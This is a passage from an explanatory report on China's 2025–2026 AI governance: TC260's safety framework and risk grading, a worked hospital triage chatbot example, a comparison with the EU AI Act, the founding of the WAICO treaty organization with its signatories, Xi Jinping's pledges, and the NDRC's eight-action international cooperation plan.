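**Controls by stage.** Version 1.0 had separate advice for developers, service providers and users. TC260 reorganized it by lifecycle stage in version 2.0, which has more than 30 measures by Geopolitechs' count. Under version 2.0, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model. Organizations should check outside tools for vulnerabilities during deployment, then keep logs and watermark the system's output once it is running. Users should avoid entering sensitive data or relying too much on AI. For extreme situations, TC260 suggested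 "circuit breakers" and controls that let a person intervene with one click.

The framework is voluntary, but Sheehan and Singer expect parts of it to become standards and regulations faster than similar guidance would in the United States. Standards for labeling AI-generated content, for example, followed within about a year of version 1.0. Sheehan and Singer also think the framework's main audience is domestic, despite the official English translation.

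Grading has moved more slowly. In January 2026 TC260's secretariat published a draft guide, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), which applies the three groups of risk and the five levels to seven lifecycle stages. On 15 July it released a draft national standard on how to classify and grade AI applications. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *China* entry on the standard both give 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments. China Briefing remarks that the period is unusually long, and the year may be a mistake, since a more usual 60 days would have ended on 13 September 2026. The MIIT recommended risk grading to other countries on 17 July, two days after China's own national standard was released as a draft.

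### Binding rules and voluntary guidance

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI for the first time. Under Article 20, the state supports AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, improves ethics norms, and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. The law is binding, but this article gives companies no specific duties. It does provide a legal basis for more detailed rules.

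Companies face more concrete obligations under regulations for particular technologies. The Chinese law firm Han Kun reviews these regulations in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026). Since March 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion have had to file them with the authorities and conduct security assessments. Similar filing duties have applied to synthetic media since January 2023. The government has since regulated generative AI, the labeling of AI content and human-like chatbots.

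| Document | Status | Binding on organizations? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics norms for new-generation AI | Published September 2021 | No |
| Science and technology ethics review measures (trial) | In force since December 2023 | Yes |
| AI ethics review and services measures (trial) | In force since March 2026 | Yes, with penalties under other laws |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force since January 2026 | Mainly sets tasks for the state |
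| Rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media | In force since 2022 and 2023 | Yes |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Published September 2025 | No |
| General guide to the safe use of AI | Draft of January 2026 | No |
| National standard on classification and grading | Draft of July 2026 | No |

TC260 also issued ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications on 19 May 2026. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* describes them as a reference that is mainly for smaller companies and creates no new rules.

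Voluntary guidance can later become compulsory. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a Chinese industry newsletter, reports that in July 2026 China's standards authority approved work on a mandatory national standard for AI agents, and that on 31 July the NDRC promised to speed up work on a general AI law.

### An example: a hospital triage chatbot

Suppose a large city hospital adapts an open-weight model into a chatbot for its phone app. Patients describe their symptoms, and the chatbot advises them to go to the emergency room, book an appointment or stay at home. A nurse sees each recommendation and can change it.

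The hospital first identifies the risks by type. The inherent risks include invented medical facts, poor results for patients whose dialect or illness was rare in the training data, and leaks of health records. The main application risk is that the chatbot sends someone with a heart attack home. Patients might also believe they are talking to a nurse, and a flaw in the original model could carry over into the hospital's version. The derivative risks include nurses losing practice in judging urgent cases and the hospital cutting their jobs.

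An assessor would then grade the chatbot's risk. The medical setting raises the grade, because an error can kill. The chatbot's level of intelligence is probably in the middle, because it can handle open conversation but a nurse makes the decision. Its scale is small, since only one hospital uses it. The assessor might reasonably choose the third level, considerable risk. The fourth level, major risk, would be easier to justify if a company offered the same chatbot to hospitals across China without a nurse making the decision. Another assessor could disagree, because the published criteria have no numerical thresholds.

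Under the draft guide, the hospital should also assess the AI safety capabilities of every organization that builds or runs the chatbot. Each organization's capability level should be at least as high as the chatbot's risk level. If the software company's level is too low, the company should improve or the hospital should replace it.

The table follows the chatbot through the guide's seven stages. The right-hand column gives the main binding duties, some of which come from China's rules on personal information and AI labels.

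| Stage | Voluntary steps in the draft guide | Main binding duties |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Decide whether the hospital needs the chatbot; grade it; name the person responsible for safety; plan for manual takeover and shutdown | Obtain ethics approval |
| Design and development | Audit open-source code; check the quality of data labels; look for tampered training data | Have a legal basis for using patients' records |
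| Verification | Test accuracy, explanations and resistance to misleading input; redesign the chatbot if it falls far short | Carry out the tests promised in the ethics application |
| Deployment | Block malicious instructions and answers outside its task; fix known vulnerabilities | Label AI-generated content |
| Operation | Monitor use; prepare for emergencies; be able to restore an earlier version | Report changes in ethical risk to the committee |
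| Continued evaluation | Repeat the tests every year; return to planning after a serious incident or major change | Undergo follow-up ethics review, generally at least every 12 months |
| Retirement | Warn users and help them switch; delete the model and data beyond recovery | Follow the rules on deleting personal data and keeping medical records |

The ethics committee would have to decide whether the project needs expert re-examination. The chatbot would probably count as a "highly autonomous" decision-making system only if no nurse were in charge. The hospital would then need the re-examination and checks about every six months. China's health regulations set further limits, such as a ban since 2022 on AI software taking a doctor's place in online consultations.

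Unusually, TC260's guide encourages organizations to arrange unconditional relief in advance for serious injuries, because it is hard to establish who is at fault when an AI system causes harm. A patient whom the chatbot had wrongly sent home could then get help immediately, before anyone had settled who was to blame, though the hospital does not have to offer this. The National Health Commission's statistics center helped draft the guide, along with Huawei and Alibaba, so health officials may take up some of its ideas.

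### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, also sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk uses are legal but require risk management, good data, records and human oversight. Some other systems, including ordinary chatbots, must meet transparency requirements, and most other AI has few or no new obligations. Separate rules cover general-purpose models.

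Under the EU AI Act, a system's risk category depends mainly on its intended use. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so a European version of the chatbot would probably count as high-risk even in one small hospital. Under the Chinese criteria, the grade also depends on the number of users and the system's capability, which makes grading more flexible but less predictable for developers. Even the highest Chinese grade indicates the severity of the risk and does not ban the system.

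The EU's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start on the same day for uses such as triage, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. According to the *AI Governance Handbook*, the Council and Parliament agreed on 7 May 2026 to simplify the rules. The high-risk duties therefore probably do not apply yet. Once they do, a company that breaks them could be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A Chinese developer that ignores TC260's five levels faces no penalty unless it also breaks a binding rule.

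## The new AI organization and Xi Jinping's pledges

The agreement to establish WAICO is the only treaty among the documents China presented in Shanghai in July 2026. Governments signed it on 16 July, the day before the NDRC and the MIIT released their plans. In his speech on 17 July, Xi Jinping added three offers of help for developing countries, two with exact numbers.

### The signing and the opening ceremony

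Foreign minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) names five of the foreign signatories. Three were deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. The Kazakh deputy prime minister also runs a ministry for AI. Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Russia sent Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff in President Putin's office. UN Secretary-General António Guterres watched the ceremony.

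China had promoted the organization since Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, but no other country had formally announced that it would join before the signing ceremony, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The ceremony was therefore the first public evidence of how many governments China had persuaded.

Xi announced the organization to the conference the next morning. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Guterres also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, and that every nation needed a seat at the table. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading international institution on AI.

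Whether WAICO is the first organization of its kind, as Xinhua claims, depends on the definition. Governments already work together in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which is linked to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes WAICO as a counterpart to GPAI for developing countries. Unlike GPAI, WAICO is to be an independent organization with its own founding treaty.

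### What the agreement sets up

The agreement defines WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization". This means its members are states and it is not part of the UN, although it follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its official aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. Its headquarters are in Shanghai. SESEC points out that China already hosts the World Data Organization in Beijing.

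WAICO's two main organs are the Council, which makes decisions, and the Secretariat, which carries them out. According to SESEC, any state can join. The Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers, and can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups.

The agreement also covers decision-making procedures, according to Xinhua's Chinese report of 19 July. But Xinhua, SESEC and the Foreign Ministry do not explain how the Council votes, who pays for the organization or how many countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The voting rules and funding will largely determine how much influence China has. If the Council needs consensus, a single member such as Lesotho could block a Chinese proposal. If it decides by majority, China would need the support of about half the members, many of which want Chinese technology and training. And if China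 pays most of the budget, it will probably have more influence than its single vote gives it.

Xinhua sets out three priorities for WAICO's work:

1. *Capacity building.* Members would exchange policies, train people, cooperate on technology and do joint research, so that developing countries can get access to AI.
2. *Matching supply with demand.* WAICO would connect countries that need AI products or skills with those that have them. It would also encourage members to spread AI through their economies and build open-source projects together.
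3. *Support for the UN.* WAICO would help carry out the Global Digital Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals, and promote what China calls a fair and reasonable system of global governance.

The list puts aid and trade ahead of rules. In November 2025 Xi said that the organization could set governance rules, but Xinhua now calls it a platform for exchange and cooperation. Xinhua also assures governments that membership will not affect their cooperation with third parties or unnecessarily constrain their AI development. The first assurance probably matters most to countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, which do business with both Chinese and American technology companies and would not want to choose between them.

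Technical standards are the main exception to this modest description. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open source. Xinhua's three priorities do not include standards. Standards are usually voluntary, but a country that builds its public systems around one set may find it expensive to switch to suppliers that use another.

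### Signed but not yet in operation

Xi told the conference that WAICO had "come into being". Two days later, Xinhua more cautiously called the signing important interim progress (重要阶段性进展) and said the agreement laid a foundation for the organization's formal establishment (正式成立), which was evidently still to come. China and the other founding members would try to get WAICO running soon. After the first additional countries had signed, SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance.

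A government that signs a treaty like this one must normally ratify or accept it at home before being bound by it. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, and the Foreign Ministry said that China was the first to ratify. Russia's government accepted it later that month. In September 2026, therefore, none of WAICO's 37 publicly named "founding members" had ratified the agreement.

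### Who signed

The table uses SESEC's list and regional groups. SESEC counts Russia as part of Asia and Georgia as part of Europe.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan (13) | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam (3) |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia (10) | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo (3) |
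| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela (4) | Dominica (1) |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia (2) | Georgia (1) |
| **Total** | **29** | **8** |

The later signings were quieter. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) describes a meeting on 31 July at which an assistant foreign minister watched five countries sign. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while Iran, Sudan and Vietnam were represented by their diplomats in China. The ambassadors of Georgia and Tanzania signed the same day, and Dominica's had signed the day before.

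The list includes no country in the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) or the European Union, and South Korea and Singapore are also missing. Of the countries with the strongest AI companies, only China belongs to WAICO, so it will be the main source of any technology the members share.

Many of the signatories already work with China in other groups. Of the ten countries that belonged to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization in 2025, all but India had signed by the end of July. Seven Southeast Asian countries had also signed, but Thailand and the Philippines had not. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations came to the conference, which means many delegations attended without signing.

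India's absence is the most important among developing countries, because India has a large technology workforce and ambitions to speak for the Global South. *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026), in the Indian magazine Outlook Business, says that membership would have given India a voice in the organization's discussions and closer contact with other developing countries. As reasons against joining, it cites India's tensions with China and its growing technology partnerships with the United States and other advanced economies. The article quotes no Indian official, so these are the magazine's own explanations, not the government's stated reasons.

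A Chinese research center, cited by SESEC, estimates that the 37 countries account for nearly half of the world's land and population. The population share is somewhat high, since by ordinary population figures the countries have about 3.3 billion people, or 40 percent of the world total, including more than 1.4 billion in China.

### Why the counts differ

Press reports give several different membership figures, mostly because of when they appeared and how they counted China.

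On the evening of the ceremony, Sputnik's *Russia, China, 25 More States Sign Agreement to Create World AI Cooperation* (2026) put the total at 27 in its headline but referred to "more than 25" other countries in the text. The Russian news agency was probably working from an incomplete list. In November, its Chinese service listed the total as Russia, China and 27 others, which matches the official figure of 29.

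That figure includes China. The Foreign Ministry's announcement is slightly ambiguous because it mentions Wang's signature first and then says that representatives of 29 countries signed, which could be read as 30 in total. Xinhua's English report gives the total as 29, says that Wang signed for China and then names some of "the other countries".

TNW, relying on Reuters, also gives a total of 29, but its breakdown adds up to 28: Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, plus 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The breakdown omits Nicaragua. TNW's Asian figure is one lower than SESEC's because it lists Russia separately.

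The eight signatures of late July brought the total to 37, and the Foreign Ministry gave a figure of 38 in November. One of the eight was from Dominica, a Caribbean island state with fewer than 100,000 people. Fudan University's English text refers to the "Dominican Ambassador", which could be read as meaning the Dominican Republic, a country of about 11 million. The two countries' Chinese names are easier to tell apart, and the state broadcaster CCTV uses the one for Dominica (多米尼克).

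### Xi's four observations

Xinhua published the speech in English as *Full text* (Xi, 2026). Xi began with the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, where young American researchers launched AI as a field. He then asked how people should live with thinking machines, keep algorithmic decisions secure, handle ethical problems and stop the AI divide from widening. He answered with four observations.

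**Openness and innovation.** Xi wanted countries to encourage open source and cooperation, and to use AI in both old and new industries. He said AI was moving from the digital world into the physical one. This part of the speech is similar to the cooperation plan.

**Risk and control.** Xi said that AI should be a trusted tool and that countries need laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency systems to prevent its misuse and keep it "always under human control". He spoke of "inherent and secondary risks", similar to the inherent and derivative risks in TC260's safety framework. The 2023 Initiative had already asked developers to keep AI under human control. Xi did not define control or say who should check it. It could mean that a person approves each decision or, much more weakly, that an engineer can only switch the system off.

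In the same passage he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He did not name the United States, but he was fairly obviously referring to it, since Washington justifies its limits on exports of advanced chips to China on national security grounds. Xi thus combined a warning about dangerous AI with a complaint about restrictions on the hardware China needs to build AI. Many American officials would see no contradiction in worrying about both AI risks and Chinese access to chips, but Xi sees restricting that access as a misuse of concerns about risk.

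**Culture.** Xi said that AI should not weaken the diversity of civilizations or the distinct cultures of individual countries. He also wanted humanity's "common values" to shape AI's values. These aims can conflict, for instance when a chatbot answers a question about religion or women's rights on which societies disagree. Xi did not say which values are common or who would decide.

Xi said countries should coordinate their AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and agree on a global framework soon. Li Qiang had named the same three subjects at the 2024 conference. Xi recognized the "important role" of the UN, a weaker phrase than "main channel" in the 2025 plan. The change may only be a matter of drafting, but it leaves more room for an organization outside the UN. Xi also warned that leaving developing countries behind would create a new historical injustice.

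### Three pledges for five years

Near the end of the speech, Xi announced China's pledges for the next five years. Xinhua's Chinese-language summary clarifies some of the details.

| Pledge | Figure | Not specified |
|---|---|---|
| AI training and seminars for developing countries | 5,000 places | Length and level of the courses; each country's share |
| AI application cooperation centers | Six groupings of countries | Number of centers, locations and budgets |
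| MAZU weather warning system | 30 countries | Which countries; what counts as using it |

The 5,000 training places work out at 1,000 a year. If China divided them equally among the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, each would get about 37 places, or seven or eight a year. That could make a real difference to a small ministry with no AI specialists, but not to the workforce of a large country like Ethiopia. The value of a place also depends on the course, since a week of lectures in Shanghai and a year of engineering training could each count as one. Still, the promise is larger than the ten workshops and seminars in China's 2024 capacity-building plan.

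Xi promised application centers for BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the African Union, the Arab League, ASEAN in Southeast Asia, and CELAC in Latin America and the Caribbean. The name suggests that the centers will help countries use existing AI, in fields such as farming or health care, rather than do basic research. In the English text, China will develop them "with" these groupings, but the Chinese word (面向) is closer to "for" or "aimed at". That wording gives the partners a less definite role in running the centers, and would also allow China to put them on its own territory. The groupings overlap heavily. Egypt, for example, belongs to the Arab League, the African Union and BRICS.

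MAZU is an AI-powered system that warns of dangerous weather. It shares its name with a sea goddess whom many coastal communities in China and Southeast Asia worship as a protector of sailors. AI can help because a trained weather model can produce a forecast quickly on fairly modest computers, while conventional forecasting needs a supercomputer that many national weather services cannot afford. But a forecast protects people only if someone turns it into a warning that reaches them in time to act.

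In the English version of this pledge, China will "enable 30 countries to use" MAZU. The Chinese version is a little weaker, in that China will promote (推动) the system's practical use in 30 countries. Xinhua's summary does not name the 30 countries or specify whether any of them already have the system. If some do, China could meet part of the target without new installations.

These are China's own pledges, not WAICO programs, and Xi did not limit them to countries that had signed the agreement. India, which belongs to both BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, could take part in two sets of centers despite staying out of WAICO. A government that only wants training or weather software has little reason to join WAICO.

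The pledges are no more legally binding than the two plans, but they are much easier to check. By July 2031, anyone with the attendance records will be able to count how many of the 5,000 places China has provided. The cooperation plan also promotes training AI talent but gives no figure, so a few new courses would be consistent with it. Neither the speech nor the plan gives a figure for compute.

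## The eight actions of the cooperation plan

The cooperation plan is roughly a thousand Chinese characters long, little more than a page in English. It contains only the eight actions, with no preamble or closing section on implementation. Most English summaries leave out the Chinese text's passages on jobs, racism and emergency response.

The NDRC released ten case studies the same day under the official English title *AI from China Benefits the World (2026)*. They give a better idea of the projects it has in mind. According to Xinhua Silk Road's *Case collection released in Shanghai highlights AI-based global cooperation for mutual benefit* (2026), the China Economic Information Service produced the collection under the NDRC's guidance, and the projects cover more than 20 countries. The China Economic Information Service is part of Xinhua, so the collection and much of the reporting on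 it come from the same organization.

The table uses the short descriptions in *《中国智·惠世界（2026）》案例集发布 诠释全球AI普惠共赢新图景* (2026), from China's official Belt and Road website (中国一带一路网). The themes come from China News Service's *中国方案促进人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026).

| Theme | Place | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Open sharing | Italy | Large AI model at the Milan Winter Olympics |
| Open sharing | Worldwide | Open-source platform for earth science |
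| Industry | Brazil | Smart-farm platform |
| Industry | Malaysia | Small AI models for rubber processing |
| Industry | Chile | System for running and maintaining the power grid |
| Industry | Indonesia | Energy-saving model for telecoms networks |
| Public well-being | Djibouti | Weather warnings for the port |
| Public well-being | United Arab Emirates | Driverless vehicles |
| Public well-being | Egypt | Screening platform for possible medicines from the Red Sea |
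| Public well-being | Not specified | Cancer screening for women through the cloud |

Nearly all of these projects apply AI to a practical task. None is mainly about standards or AI safety, the subjects of the sixth and seventh actions.

### 1. Data supply

The NDRC and its partners want data to move across borders efficiently, conveniently and securely, so they propose to build and run cross-border trusted data spaces "in some fields" (在部分领域). They also propose joint work on datasets for particular industries and on corpora, the large collections of text that developers use to train language models.

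A trusted data space lets one party use another's data without simply receiving a copy. Suppose hospitals in Kenya hold images of cervical cells, and a Chinese company wants to use them to improve a cancer-screening model. The hospitals publish a description of the images in a shared catalogue but keep the images. The two sides agree on terms, for example that the company may train one model for six months and may not download anything. Software at both ends turns these terms into access controls. The company sends its program to a closed computing environment, where it trains the model on the images. Only the improved model leaves, after a check that nobody could use it to reconstruct a patient's data. The system also keeps a log so an auditor can see who used which data.

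Even with this technology, Kenyan law would have to allow this use of patients' records, and China has its own restrictions on data leaving the country. Both sides must also trust whoever runs the system. The cooperation plan does not name any fields, partner countries or operators. The National Data Administration, which the NDRC oversees, has set a domestic target of more than 100 trusted data spaces by 2028, but the NDRC gives no number for cross-border ones.

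The proposal for multilingual corpora could matter more to small countries. Language models work badly in languages with little digital text, and a government can help by contributing schoolbooks, broadcasts or parliamentary records. The text does not specify who would own the resulting corpora or whether companies could use them for free.

The collection's earth-science platform is probably GeoGPT, a model from Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou. 浙江日报's *让AI学会“探秘地球”* (2026) reports that the national center behind GeoGPT has gathered more than 3 petabytes (3 million gigabytes) of geoscience data. The team says that over 70 percent of the information in the field is in raw observations, such as seismic waves and satellite images, rather than in the text of research papers. The lab and Nanjing University have also used GeoGPT and two established fossil and rock databases to build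 a model that places geological records on a common timeline. The researchers hope to date events to within about ten thousand years instead of a million. GeoGPT shows why pooled data are valuable, but fossil data are easy to share because few governments would object and the data raise none of the privacy problems of medical images.

### 2. Affordable computing

The second action contains the plan's clearest offer, to "provide inclusive AI computing services to developing countries" (面向发展中国家提供普惠智算服务). The word translated as "inclusive", 普惠, describes something that everyone can get on reasonable terms, which implies low prices but not a free service. Pan Helin, an economist on an MIIT expert committee, told Global Times that this offer was a key focus of the plan.

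A Chinese company could provide such a service by renting out capacity in its own data centers over the internet. Customers could start quickly, but their data would go abroad, and a damaged cable or a political dispute could cut them off. The company could instead build a data center in the customer's country, but this would require reliable electricity, cooling and engineers. The NDRC and its partners also propose to link computing facilities through a shared scheduling system that would find idle chips and send work to them. This would be difficult because software written for Nvidia's chips does not automatically run on Huawei's.

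The MAZU weather system already works partly this way. National weather services in more than 40 countries have used it through the cloud, according to Xinhua's *中国“妈祖”方案赋能非洲多地防灾减灾* (2026). The head of Cameroon's service, Simplice Tchinda Tazo, told Xinhua that many African and South Asian countries have few weather stations and little computing capacity, and that cloud access makes the system easier to adopt.

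Djibouti, one of the ten case studies, has its own version of MAZU. Sudden heat, gales and downpours at the Doraleh port have caused shutdowns, equipment failures and heatstroke (Xinhua Silk Road, 2026). China donated the first version in July 2025, and it went into operation that December (the China Meteorological Administration's *MAZU-Djibouti 2.0 delivered to the Republic of Djibouti*). Port managers and work crews can now receive graded warnings 24 hours ahead of extreme weather. The weather agency handed over version 2.0 on the day the NDRC released the cooperation plan. The new version forecasts three days ahead on a 3-kilometer grid, down from 9 kilometers, and updates every six hours. It will be in use by the end of 2026, according to 新华社's *中国气象智能预警方案“妈祖（MAZU）”吉布提2.0版交付* (2026).

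The new version includes a terminal with forecasting models built into its chips, so some of the computing happens on site. The agency also launched a more general product at the conference, the MAZU-FengYun Satellite AI Box, which lets countries with limited computing infrastructure receive Chinese satellite data and run forecasts locally (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiatives boost early weather warnings* (2026)).

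Xi pledged to bring MAZU into use in 30 countries. Its cloud service already reaches more than 40, so the pledge makes sense only if it refers to more than cloud access, most likely customized versions. *China to extend AI-powered meteorological early warning system to 30 countries*, from Pakistan's state news agency, APP, names seven countries with such versions.

MAZU is weaker evidence that China, itself short of advanced chips, can meet the broader need for compute. Training a language model or offering one to millions of people takes far more compute than running a weather service. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had a suggestion for governments planning their own data centers that was more practical than anything in the cooperation plan. CGAIG reports that he wanted the experience of developing countries turned into models that others could copy, with advice on budgets,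 technology and suppliers.

Under the rest of the action, countries would jointly build infrastructure that runs on green energy and reduce the carbon emissions of computing facilities. The Indonesian case study is related, but it is about saving energy in telecoms networks, not supplying compute.

### 3. Open-source sharing

In the third action, the NDRC and its partners encourage countries to build international open-source communities and share large models, basic algorithms and software tools. They also want common compliance rules and safety guidelines, and support countries that adapt open-source models to local needs.

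To adapt a model, a university or company downloads its parameters and trains it further on local material, such as court rulings in Swahili. It then tests the adapted model and runs it on its own computers. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, and the original developer cannot later withdraw the model or raise its price. Compliance rules would cover matters such as licenses, the origin of the code and responsibility for defects.

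China has strong models to offer. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) uses Kimi K3 as an example. Anyone can download it, and with 2.8 trillion parameters it was the largest open-source model in the world in August 2026. Its size limits who can use it. If each parameter takes up one byte, the model needs 2.8 terabytes of memory just to load, or about 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compression can reduce this, but a weather office or a small university would still do better with a smaller model. The third action depends partly on the second, because free models are of little use without affordable compute.

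The 2025 plan limited the free flow of open-source technology to "non-sensitive" resources. The 2026 text drops that word, and its only condition is that the open-source ecosystem be "safe and orderly" (安全有序). The new wording is more generous, although China later moved to limit exports of some AI technology.

### 4. Applications across industries

The fourth action extends the domestic AI+ policy to foreign partners. It covers science, manufacturing, health care, education, agriculture and government. The NDRC and its partners also propose cross-border platforms for industrial cooperation and more help for developing countries to build digital skills and capacity.

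An industrial platform of this kind mainly matches factories with suppliers. A factory describes a problem, such as too many defective tires, and suppliers propose a solution. The UN Industrial Development Organization launched one for industrial AI at the same conference, according to Xinhua's *“中国方案”推动人工智能向善普惠发展* (2026). Such platforms suit Chinese exporters. An executive at Coowa, a Chinese robotics company, told Xinhua that foreign customers were moving from buying single products to trusting complete systems, and that Coowa planned to expand in the Middle East and Western Europe.

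The case study from Brazil describes a "science and technology backyard" (科技小院), a small research station that Chinese and Brazilian partners run on a working farm outside Brasília. China News Service shows Sérgio Sauer, the Brazilian professor in charge, watching soil moisture on a large screen. When one field is nearly too dry, he marks the area and starts 25 minutes of irrigation. Valves several kilometers away open almost at once. The system is clearly useful, but the scene involves only sensors and remote control. It is unclear what the AI does, since a person notices the dry field and decides how much water it needs.

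The action also covers AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The text promotes their "规范 application and innovative development". Global Times and LexisNexis translate 规范 as "standardized", which suggests technical compatibility, but it can also mean "in line with the rules", which suggests regulation. The NDRC may want both, but it does not say which rules agents should follow or who is responsible when an agent makes an expensive mistake.

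### 5. Joint training of talent

Under the fifth action, universities, research institutes and companies would train leading AI specialists together. Countries would also develop common occupational standards and a system of skills certificates. The NDRC and its partners also want to improve the general public's knowledge of AI and protect vulnerable groups.

Joint training usually means that students divide their time between two universities or have a supervisor in each country. For certificates, governments first have to agree on what a data engineer, for example, should know, then how to test it, and finally whether to accept each other's results. A Kenyan engineer could then use a certificate from Nairobi to apply for a job in Kuala Lumpur. If the courses teach only Chinese software and chips, the graduates will tend to recommend Chinese products to their employers.

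Ethiopia's meteorological institute received more limited training. It installed the MAZU system, and visiting Chinese experts taught the staff to use it. Asaminew Teshome, the institute's deputy head, told Xinhua that the staff now combine satellite data with readings from local stations to forecast the weather for the next few hours. The institute also plans to share what it has learned with other African weather services.

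The Chinese weather agency plans to train 2,000 people over three years and offer 100 scholarships and 50 posts for visiting scholars, according to China Daily's *Chinese solution provides 'early warnings for all'*. China Daily (2026) describes the general aim of Chinese training as helping partner countries "leapfrog from technology importers to independent innovators". The scholarships may help with that, but a short course in operating a Chinese system mostly teaches people to use it well.

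Under the last sentence of the action, countries should "jointly respond" (共同应对) to the effects of rapid AI development on jobs. The text does not mention retraining, unemployment benefits or the call centers and data-labeling firms that employ many people in developing countries. The sentence also fits awkwardly with the fourth action, in which the same agencies promote AI throughout the economy.

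### 6. Rules and standards

The sixth action is to align technical standards, governance rules and national AI development strategies. The NDRC and its partners propose creating a common system of standards, developing and revising international standards, and setting up a mechanism to coordinate existing ones.

Technical standards are the easiest of the three to align. Suppose Indonesia and China both test whether medical chatbots give accurate answers, but use different questions and pass marks. Their standards bodies would first list the differences between the tests. The two countries could then adopt one international test, keep their own tests and publish a table showing which parts are equivalent, or accept each other's results. Each option would save developers from testing the same product twice. Governance rules are harder to align because they are part of national law. Development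 strategies are also harder because they reflect competing economic interests, and few governments would change theirs to suit another country.

Compatibility can save a lot of routine work. Furrukh Bashir, head of research at Pakistan's weather service, told Xinhua that staff used to combine datasets from different sources by hand. MAZU now puts observations, satellite data and forecasting model output on one platform.

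AI agents create a newer problem of the same kind. When a traveler's agent sends a request to an airline's agent, the airline's agent needs a way to identify whom the other agent represents, check how much it may spend and interpret its messages. A separate initiative on trust and interoperability between agents (智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议) came out at the Shanghai conference.

Xinhua says that over the past three years China led or took part in writing more than a quarter of international AI standards. This is a loose measure of influence, since taking part can mean anything from drafting the main text to sending a few comments. Houlin Zhao, a Chinese former head of the International Telecommunication Union, said at the conference that developing countries should help create rules, not just receive them. Whether they could do so here depends on who belongs to the coordination mechanism and how it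 makes decisions, which the text does not specify.

### 7. Safety governance

In the seventh action, the NDRC and its partners propose common mechanisms for governing AI safety. Countries would share information about cybersecurity threats, cooperate in emergencies, and prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. They would also study how to make AI more explainable, transparent and safe. The rest of the action covers data governance and open platforms for exchanging good practice.

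Cybersecurity teams already warn each other about attacks by sharing technical traces, such as the addresses of the attacker's servers and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. The recipients can then block the servers and search their own systems for the files. For AI, a warning might concern a tampered model on a download site, poisoned training data or a prompt that makes chatbots ignore their safeguards. The Xinhua article cites a report that AI-driven cyberattacks rose by 89 percent in 2025. The exact figure depends on how investigators decide whether AI drove an attack, but the reported rise helps explain why the action puts cybersecurity first.

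Sharing this information requires trust, because details of an unrepaired flaw are as useful to attackers as to defenders. China's own rules also limit sharing. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report security flaws to the MIIT within two days. The rules also forbid giving details of undisclosed flaws to any foreign organization or person other than the product's supplier. The cooperation plan does not mention an exception, so another government could reasonably ask what China could send in return.

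Cooperation in emergencies needs preparation. If criminals hid malicious code in a popular open-source model used by hospitals in ten countries, each country would need a team that answers at any hour and has the authority to act. The team that found the code would warn the others and tell them how to recognize the tampered version. The teams would take it out of service, preserve evidence for the police and agree on when a repaired version is safe to use. If nobody had set up these contacts beforehand, the warning might go to the wrong ministry and sit unread over a weekend.

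The text names no contact points and proposes no joint exercises. It mentions emergency response (应急处置) in the same phrase as cybersecurity threats, so it may not cover accidents that involve no attacker, such as a medical model that gives wrong doses after an update. The 2025 plan dealt with AI threats and emergencies more generally.

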